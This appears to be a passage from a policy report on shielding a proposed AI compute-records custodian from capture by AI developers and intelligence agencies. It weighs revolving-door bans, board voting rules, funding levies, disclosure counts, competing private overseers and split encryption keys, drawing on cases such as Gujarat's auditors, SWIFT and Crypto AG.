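These figures probably understate both the benefits and the harms of a real employment ban, because the federal rule does not stop anyone from taking the job. A former SEC lawyer can join a firm that defends clients against the SEC and advise her colleagues, as long as she does not contact the agency herself. Covington's *Don't Get Stuck in the Revolving Door* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that a separate rule against "switching sides" covers all former executive branch employees. But a compute auditor's knowledge of what the custodian checks would be valuable to a developer even if she never spoke to the custodian again.

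Staff can also evade restrictions that apply only above a salary threshold. Wirsching, in *Sorting for K Street*, studied a 2007 law that tightened a one-year lobbying restriction on congressional staff who earn at least 75% of a member's pay. After it passed, staff salaries clustered just below that level. Dropping below it raised staff members' chance of becoming lobbyists straight after leaving by about two percentage points, compared with an average of 1.5%. Earlier research had found that the law worked, but it compared staff above and below the threshold even though they could choose which side to be on. A custodian should base its restriction on the records a person has handled, because staff can't avoid such a rule by turning down a raise.

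Kempf prefers a narrow ban that covers only companies whose work an analyst has recently rated, because a broad ban would weaken analysts' incentive to become good at the job. If everyone at a custodian worked on every developer, even a narrow ban would cover all the developers. If each auditor worked on only two of five developers, she could still move to the other three, though they might hire her partly for what she knew about their rivals.

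De Chiara and Schwarz suggest making a revolving-door ban depend on what the official reported. In their model, a job offer can corrupt more effectively than a bribe, because everyone can see that the firm rewards lenient officials. They find that a conditional rule usually works better than a blanket ban. For example, a custodian could let an auditor join a developer immediately if she had reported a serious violation there, but make her wait if she had found nothing. Auditors planning to leave might then report violations that didn't exist, so someone else would have to confirm each finding.

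Researchers disagree about how much talent a ban would drive away. Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that their results do not justify a ban, since it could deter good candidates and reduce staff effort. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports a similar warning from Lucca and colleagues. However, *Jumping without parachutes* (Gamalerio and Trombetta, 2025) found that a cooling-off rule in Italian towns raised the average education of candidates and elected mayors. They isolated the rule's effect by using the population threshold at which it applies. Engineers with offers from AI companies may react differently from politicians, though.

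A custodian could reduce the burden of a waiting period by paying people during it. If 14% of a staff of 20 left each year, as the later group of bank regulators did, about three people would be on paid leave at any time. At $300,000 each, this would cost $900,000 a year, or 9% of a $10 million budget. Even with pay, a year away from research could seriously damage a career because AI changes so quickly.

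None of this would do much against security drift. The one-year federal rule bars contacts on behalf of anyone "except the United States", so an official who moves to another agency can deal with former colleagues at once. A custodian that copied the rule would restrict a former auditor's work for Google but not for the NSA. A ban that also covered intelligence agencies would be easy to write but harder to enforce, because an agency may be able to conceal whom it employs.

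### Shares, loans and mixed teams

The other common rules have been tested much less. Most of the evidence in the table comes from cases in earlier sections, and the rest is indirect.

| Rule | Against industry drift | Against security drift | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shares in developers | Removes a direct stake | No effect | Loses recruits who cannot sell | No direct test |
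| No staff on loan | Ends reliance on a developer's payroll | Ends reliance on an agency's payroll | Loses short-term specialists | UNSCOM and its successor |
| Cap on staff from one employer | Limits a shared outlook | Works if all security agencies count as one employer | Turns away good candidates | No direct test |
| Reviewers with different backgrounds | Someone may question a familiar excuse | Someone may question a routine request | Two people for each review | SEC accountants, indirectly |
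| Rotation between developers | Interrupts friendships | Little effect | Months of relearning | Gujarat's three-year limit did little |
| Senior technical posts | Gives staff a future inside | The same | Higher pay | Bank regulators' departures, indirectly |
| Experts on the permanent staff | Can challenge a developer's categories | Can assess an agency's advice | Hard to recruit | NIST and the NSA's algorithm |

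Owning shares in a developer gives even honest staff a conflict of interest. An auditor with $2 million of stock in a developer loses $20,000 if her finding lowers the share price by 1%. A strict ban on owning such shares would exclude many former employees of private AI companies, because those shares can be hard to sell. A more practical rule would keep these recruits away from their former employer's records until they have sold their shares.

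Requiring mixed pairs of reviewers looks better than capping how many can come from one company. Suppose six of a custodian's 12 reviewers used to work for the same developer. If the custodian picks two at random to review one of that developer's runs, there is a 23% chance that both are former employees. A cap of three from any one company would cut this to about 5%, but the custodian would have to turn away three qualified people. Requiring that at least one reviewer in each pair has never worked for the developer would cut the chance to zero without turning anyone away. A cap would still be useful for the group that writes the classification manual, where six former colleagues could settle a definition before anyone else objected.

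The accountants in Kubic and Toynbee's study lost their bias by staying at the SEC. Moving reviewers between developers every few years would preserve that benefit, because they would stay at the custodian. Limiting everyone to a short term there would lose it, and at any given time most of the staff would be looking for their next job.

Staff will stay for long careers only if promotions are worth accepting. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that officials who stayed under the salary threshold had earned more bonuses and promotions than their peers, but accepted fewer promotions as they approached it. A custodian that restricted only its senior staff would give its best people the same reason to avoid senior posts. If the restriction also covered junior reviewers, a promotion would raise their pay without closing off any more future jobs.

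## Boards, funding and disclosure rules compared across the cases

The table sets out who owned and paid each of the seven bodies, which way it drifted, and what followed.

| Body | Owner | Payer | Drift | Route | How it came to light | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST (encryption guideline) | US government | Taxpayers | Security | NSA expertise and a duty to consult it | Cryptographers' warnings, then leaked documents | Withdrawal of the algorithm; in-house experts | NIST still consults the NSA |
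| Stock-trading audit trail | Exchanges and FINRA | Exchanges and brokers | Industry, over money | Exchanges' votes on the operating committee | Public filings and lawsuits | Penalties for delay; a court ruling on fees | SEC has proposed taking it over |
| Gujarat's pollution auditors | Private firms | The audited plants | Industry | Plants chose and paid their auditors | Independent measurements | Random assignment, fixed fees, back-checks | False passes fell by about 80% in the trial; the state left out on-site back-checks |
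| SWIFT | Member banks | Member banks | Security | Subpoenas and private negotiation | Press reports | European storage; a public agreement; outside checks | Bulk transfers continue under tighter rules |
| UNSCOM | United Nations | UN, and governments that lent staff | Security | Borrowed staff, equipment and codebreakers | Press reports | A successor with its own staff | More independence, but continued pressure |
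| ARC | Nine airlines | Industry fees and federal contracts | Security | Sales of searches | A procurement notice that a reporter found | Pressure from the press and Congress | Sales ended; an agency looked for other sellers |
| NHS Digital | UK government | Taxpayers | Security | Political pressure and a law that permitted disclosure | Its chair's objections, published counts, hearings | MPs' threat to change the law | Agreement withdrawn; later merger into NHS England |

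Public and private bodies both grew closer to security agencies, so the type of owner alone offers little protection. Money explains the two industry cases fairly well. Except at ARC, security agencies relied less on money than on the body's lack of expertise or its belief that it could not refuse a request. NIST had no expert on elliptic curves, UNSCOM had no codebreakers, and NHS Digital's chair described a choice as an obligation.

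Outsiders exposed most of the drift. Reporters revealed what was happening at SWIFT, UNSCOM and ARC, and economists measured the false readings in Gujarat. No board is known to have stopped the drift at its own organisation, although HSCIC's chair tried. The table cannot show how often capture happens, because it would omit any body whose dealings stayed secret or that quietly resisted.

The most effective changes took a decision away from whoever benefited from it. In Gujarat, auditors were chosen by lottery. The inspectors who found fault with Europol's checks, unlike Europol itself, received no leads from the US Treasury.

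### Remedies that conflict

Strict confidentiality keeps customers' records away from an intelligence agency, but it also stops outsiders from seeing when an auditor has accepted a doubtful classification. A custodian could reduce this conflict by keeping customer records closed and publishing its rulings on what counts as capabilities research. Developers would still ask it to remove trade secrets from the rulings, and METR's experience suggests they would request extensive redactions. An outside reviewer would therefore need to read the unredacted rulings.

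Government oversight creates a similar problem. The SEC's direct access to the stock-trading audit trail makes it hard for exchanges to hide records, but the same access to a compute ledger would show officials what AI companies' customers were doing. The overseer could instead be allowed to inspect the custodian's decisions and its log of agency requests, but not to copy the underlying records. The overseer should not be a police agency, for the same reason that Europol was a strange choice to check the SWIFT requests.

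Keeping AI developers and intelligence agencies at a distance would deprive the custodian of expertise. Reiss (2012) argues that scholars should work out when close contact between industry and regulators serves the public, instead of calling it all capture. Companies can warn a regulator about unintended consequences, for example. Some modern training methods use much of their computing time to generate answers, which can look from outside like serving customers. A custodian that never spoke to developers might misclassify those hours. It might also miss an undeclared data centre if it had no contact with intelligence agencies.

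Both groups could comment in writing on the custodian's general rules without seeing individual records. Brokers had an advisory role in the stock-trading audit trail, but Citadel Securities complained that the exchanges ignored their advice. A custodian should therefore have to publish the comments and its reply. It could still reject good advice, but it would have to give reasons.

### Whether seats for both sides would cancel out

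Developers and government agencies that sit on the same board could trade votes, because the two sides care most about different questions. This weakens the case for giving both of them seats, which is that developers would resist handing over customers' records and agencies would resist letting developers falsify their own records.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developers gain 10 points if a report of a violation is buried and lose 3 if some foreign customers' records are released. An intelligence agency gains 10 points if the records are released and loses 2 if the report is buried. If each side votes for its own interest on each question, they disagree on both. If they trade votes, the developers gain 7 points and the agency gains 8, but the public doesn't see the report and the customers lose their privacy.

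Rachel Barkow's *Insulating Agencies* (Texas Law Review, 2010) is one of the main studies of how to protect an agency from capture. She considers only agencies under one-sided pressure and notes that other designs may suit agencies that face powerful interests on different sides. In *Designing Agency Independence*, a review of Barkow's article, Metzger (2011) observes that the right structure depends on what the agency should be independent from. A compute-data custodian needs protection from developers, from security agencies and from deals between them.

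Some developers also sell to the military. In mid-2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic spent about that much on compute every four days in the first half of 2026, so the money alone would probably not decide how a developer voted. But the government can also delay a developer's products, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. A defence contractor can still be in open dispute with the administration, as Anthropic was that spring, but a board should not count on one to oppose a security agency.

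### A nine-seat board

Suppose a custodian's board has three members from industry, two from government and four who represent the public. The board votes on whether to publish reports that a developer broke the rules, and on whether to release records in situations the mandate does not cover.

| Votes required | Can industry and government release records together? | Can industry block a report alone? |
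|---|---|---|
| Five for everything | Yes, with exactly five votes | No, because the other six can pass it |
| Seven for everything | No, they are two votes short | Yes, because the other six are one vote short |
| Four for reports, seven for releases | No, they are two votes short | No, because the four public members can publish it |

Under a simple majority rule, industry and government could also block a report together, since the public members have only four votes. Requiring seven votes for everything prevents improper releases but gives industry a veto over reports about itself. The split rule avoids both problems because a release needs the support of at least two public members and one industry member, while the public members can publish a report on their own.

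The split rule has a weak point, because all four public members must agree to publish a report if everyone else opposes it. If each has a 20% chance of giving in to pressure, independently of the others, the report has a 59% chance of failing. An empty public seat would also block the report. Letting any three public members publish a report would cut the risk to 18%. Accepting votes from any three members would be a mistake, because the three industry members could then publish accusations against a rival on their own.

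Industry needs just one ally to do this, even with four votes required. A report should therefore start with a finding by the custodian's staff, and the accused company should have a chance to reply.

How well the seven-vote rule works also depends on who decides whether a release falls outside the mandate. If the chair or a simple majority can decide, industry and government could call a release routine and avoid the higher threshold. The charter should therefore require seven votes to call a release routine, or leave that decision to a court. Even then, two public members who gave in to pressure could supply the missing votes for a release.

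Outsiders can also obtain a custodian's information without a board vote. A director can pass a draft to an employer, as members of UNMOVIC's College of Commissioners did with their governments. An employee can copy files, or a foreign intelligence service can break into the computers. The custodian would also have to obey a valid secret order, regardless of the board's view.

### Appointing and removing directors

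Fixed terms and protection from dismissal are the traditional ways to make an agency independent. Barkow considers them useful but insufficient. She cites an estimate that new US presidents have needed nine or ten months on average to gain a majority on independent commissions. Presidents can often replace the chair sooner, and the chair usually controls the staff and much of the budget.

The White House can also influence agencies informally. Barkow cites a study that found 19 White House offices involved in environmental rulemaking under two presidents, and reports that Vice President Dick Cheney contacted lower-ranking agency officials directly. Former officials described something similar at NIST's testing centre in 2026.

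Staggered terms would not protect the nine-seat board if the president appointed all the public members. With eight-year terms and one public seat falling vacant every two years, a president would fill two of the four public seats in a single term. Those two members, the two government members and the three industry members would have the seven votes needed to release records. If four bodies, such as the courts, a privacy regulator, a scientific academy and the largest opposition party, each appointed one public member, the president could not appoint any.

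The United States also limits how far a law can protect directors from dismissal. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. Making the custodian a private body might not avoid this limit. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees company auditors, is formally a private nonprofit, but in 2010 the court struck down part of its members' protection from removal.

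Barkow also argues that required qualifications make it harder to appoint someone for loyalty alone. Two of the accounting board's five members must be certified accountants, for instance, and a custodian could reserve seats for a cryptographer and someone who has run large training jobs. Barkow adds that members with different loyalties are more likely to dissent in public, which acts as a "fire alarm" for legislators. A custodian's directors should have the right to publish dissents that don't reveal protected records, because a minority that can only complain in private is easy to ignore.

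In *Agency Hygiene*, Nicholas Bagley (2010) replies to Barkow that structural reforms may be politically impossible once an agency has been captured. He suggests a body within the executive branch to investigate and document capture, with rules that push Congress to act on its recommendations. His first point is a reason to write the rules before a custodian exists, while no company or agency depends on its weaknesses. An investigator inside the executive branch might be good at detecting a custodian's drift toward industry, but it would be poorly placed to expose what intelligence agencies were doing.

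### A third party with real powers

*Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) proposes a different approach to capture, in which a public-interest group would watch both the regulator and the companies. The group would have the same information as the regulator, the same right to take violations to court, and a seat in the regulator's negotiations with companies.

The argument starts from a repeated game between a regulator and a firm. The firm can comply in good faith or look for loopholes, and the regulator can be flexible or punish every slip. Both do better if they cooperate, but each is tempted to exploit the other. A regulator that has come to care about the firm is less tempted to punish it for honest mistakes, so some forms of capture can make cooperation more stable. But the same sympathy makes the regulator slower to respond when the firm cheats. Rotating staff or limiting their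 discretion would reduce the sympathy but also lose the cooperation. A third party could object to the cheating without ending the cooperation.

Ayres and Braithwaite call their case "purely theoretical", and *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that they underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. This is a concern in AI, where some safety groups receive money from people who have invested in AI companies. Braithwaite has kept to the basic claim, writing in *Responsive regulation*, a short summary on his website, that money will capture and corrupt regulation unless a third party takes part.

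Someone also has to choose the group. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss letting political parties put their choices in election platforms, or giving citizens vouchers to assign to groups they trust. The group would not need to attend every meeting. In the early 1980s an Australian consumer federation sat on only about 50 standards committees at a time. It declined other seats but asked for drafts and minutes, and the standards body knew the federation could cause trouble if it found out about something late.

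A compute-data custodian could give such a group the right to join any review of a developer. Giving it full access to the records would be riskier, because an intelligence agency would then have another organisation to approach for them. The group could do most of its work with classification rulings, back-check results and counts of agency requests. If it needed to see customer data in a dispute, it could inspect a sample on the custodian's premises without taking copies.

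### Competing private overseers

Two recent proposals would use competition instead of a single overseer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers who chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

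*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes requiring developers to hire a licensed overseer. The government would set the outcome, such as a maximum level of risk, and the overseers would develop the tests and rules to achieve it. Hadfield thinks a market for overseers would attract money and experts that governments cannot. She developed the idea with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the companies choosing an overseer.

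One objection is that companies will choose the mildest overseer. Barkow describes how this happened in American banking. Two federal regulators depended on fees from the institutions they supervised, and a bank could switch regulators with little effect on its business. The regulators competed for fees by using their powers to override state consumer protection laws. Some scholars, Barkow notes, doubt that banks shopped for regulators this way, but the incentive was clear.

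Hadfield replies that an overseer that fails to meet the government's targets would lose its licence and all its clients. She thinks capture is probably no more likely than with a public regulator, and perhaps less. Her reply works only if the government can detect leniency. Suppose an overseer has two clients who each pay $5 million a year, and could win a third client at the same fee by being lenient. It would earn $10 million by being strict and $15 million by being lenient. Counting only that year's income, leniency is more profitable if the chance of losing the licence is below one in three. The expected loss of future income would strengthen the deterrent. But the threat would hardly deter an overseer that would have no clients if it were strict, because it would have no income to protect.

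Ball says his plan also includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. But membership is voluntary, so a developer could still leave the plan altogether if every overseer became too strict. The legal protection would have to be valuable enough to make it stay.

Back-checks of compute records could expose an overseer that was lenient about hours and hardware, but would do little to expose one that was lenient about what counts as capabilities research. In a safer version, overseers would compete on measured accuracy, and a lottery or a public body would assign them to developers, as in Gujarat. This would reduce the pressure to find cheaper methods.

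Neither competition nor licensing solves the security problem. Several overseers would each hold a smaller share of the records, so no single raid or order would expose everything. But the government could threaten to withdraw an overseer's licence if it refused an informal request, so a court should review any withdrawal. Hadfield also proposes a register of advanced models that would be confidential to the government. This would protect developers' secrets from rivals, but intelligence agencies are part of the government, so the register would need limits on who could read it.

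### A levy that nobody can withhold

A custodian needs income that neither developers nor officials can cut after an unwelcome report. Barkow cites Arthur Levitt, SEC chair from 1993 to 2001, who said Congress constantly threatened to cut the agency's budget if it regulated aggressively. The Consumer Product Safety Commission could send its budget request to Congress without waiting for the White House, but by 2010 it had gone decades without an increase. Barkow prefers mandatory fees on the regulated industry, which fund the Federal Reserve and the accounting board.

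Even a small levy could pay for a custodian. At its spending rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would spend about $17.9 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. A 0.1% levy on that spending would raise $17.9 million from Anthropic alone, compared with the $10 million that NIST's testing centre receives in total.

However, a fixed percentage would make the custodian's income grow with the industry's use of compute. If developers agreed to slow down, the custodian would lose money just as it had to check whether they were complying. The law could instead set the total budget for several years, adjust it for inflation, and divide the cost among developers according to size. Developers should not set the budget, as the exchanges did for the stock-trading audit trail, and they should not be able to avoid the levy by choosing another overseer.

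A levy does not stop a custodian from earning money elsewhere. ARC already had income from its industry when it sold searches to federal agencies, so a custodian with a levy would still need a ban on sales. A levy also cannot bind future legislators. Barkow mentions a warning that Congress may be more likely to abolish an agency funded outside the normal budget process if it decides that keeping the agency costs more than closing it.

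### Counting requests and naming owners

Regular figures on access requests would help outsiders notice security drift, but the number of requests is a poor measure of how much data is handed over. SWIFT received 64 subpoenas in almost five years, yet each could cover weeks of messages connected with whole countries. A custodian should also publish how many customers' records it handed over, to which agency and under what law, and how many requests it refused. A low refusal rate could mean that requests were well prepared or that nobody checked them, so an outside reviewer would need to read a sample.

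The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 lets recipients of national security orders publish counts only in bands, the narrowest of which start with 0 to 99. Such bands are informative for a company with millions of users, but a custodian with 30 large customers could hand over every customer's records and still report "0 to 99". Congress would have to allow exact figures, perhaps after a delay, to make the counts useful.

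The public also needs to know who owns the custodian and its main suppliers. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. A law firm in Liechtenstein helped hide the owners. The two agencies had the machines rigged so they could read customers' messages, and most employees did not know. The Germans left in the early 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company.

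Crypto AG is an extreme case because its owners controlled it throughout and so did not need to capture it. They used its reputation for Swiss neutrality to attract customers. A declaration of ownership alone would not have helped, since the owners were willing to lie. A custodian should at least have no shares that anyone could secretly buy, and should trace who owns the companies that supply its software and hardware. It should also let independent cryptographers test its systems, because they might find a weakness even if the supplier's paperwork looked genuine.

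### Orders the board cannot refuse

In the United States, the FBI can use national security letters to obtain certain customer records from communications and financial companies without a judge's approval, and can often forbid the companies to tell anyone. A similar power over compute records would let an agency obtain them without the approval of the nine-seat board. The custodian could challenge an order in court, but if it lost, it would have to comply even if the board had voted unanimously against disclosure.

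A custodian can still limit what such an order reaches by holding less data. In 2016 a federal grand jury subpoenaed the developer of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, for information about two phone numbers. One had no account. For the other, the developer could provide only the dates the user created the account and last connected, because it had kept nothing else.

A custodian could hold each developer's totals, its own rulings and hashes of the detailed logs, while the developer kept the logs themselves. During a review, auditors could compare a log with its hash to see whether the log had changed. If the custodian needed codes for individual customers, it could delete them after 60 days. It would then hold about 3% as many codes at any time as it would if it kept them for five years. Deletion offers less protection against repeated orders, because an agency could collect a fresh copy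 every month, so data are safer if the custodian never receives them.

The United Nations brief on verifying AI describes ways to check compute without collecting much data. Tamper-detecting meters could measure a data centre's power use and the traffic between its chips without showing what the chips were calculating. In "confidential computing", a developer and an auditor agree on a program that runs on private data from both and reveals only the result. The brief warns that this may not withstand attacks by governments. Experts disagree about whether more secure hardware is feasible. The most optimistic think it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible. Countries could also jointly build and guard neutral data centres for the most sensitive checks.

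If the custodian has to keep some sensitive records, it can encrypt them and divide the key among several bodies. A simple method uses a straight line. Suppose the key is 7, and the custodian picks a secret slope of 3:

value = 7 + 3 × position

The key is 7, the value at position 0 on a line that rises by 3 at each step, so the values at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16. The custodian gives one of these three values to each of three bodies as its share, then destroys the original key and slope. Any two bodies can work out the line from their shares and recover the key, but one body alone cannot, because many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the key.

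Choosing how many shares to require involves the same trade-off as setting the board's voting rules. Suppose each body has a 10% chance of giving its share to an agency and a separate 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to help auditors.

| Shares required | Chance that the agency gets the key | Chance that auditors cannot get it |
|---|---|---|
| One body holds the whole key | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
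| Three of three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring two of three bodies to cooperate is better than relying on a single holder on both counts. But the figures assume that the bodies act independently, and one government could order all three to cooperate if they were in the same country. The bodies should therefore be in different countries and have different purposes, such as a privacy regulator, a university and a scientific academy. Lawrence Baxter, writing about financial regulation, thinks it implausible that any one group could capture several regulators with different missions. Developers should not hold shares, because they could refuse to cooperate when the records concerned their own conduct.

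Split keys protect only the custodian's copy, and only until auditors unlock it, so the auditors should open records on a secure computer that gives them an answer and erases the rest. An agency could also try to change the system itself. In early 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to create a way into its customers' encrypted backups. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption in Britain. A custodian might similarly have to choose between weakening its protection and ceasing to hold the records.
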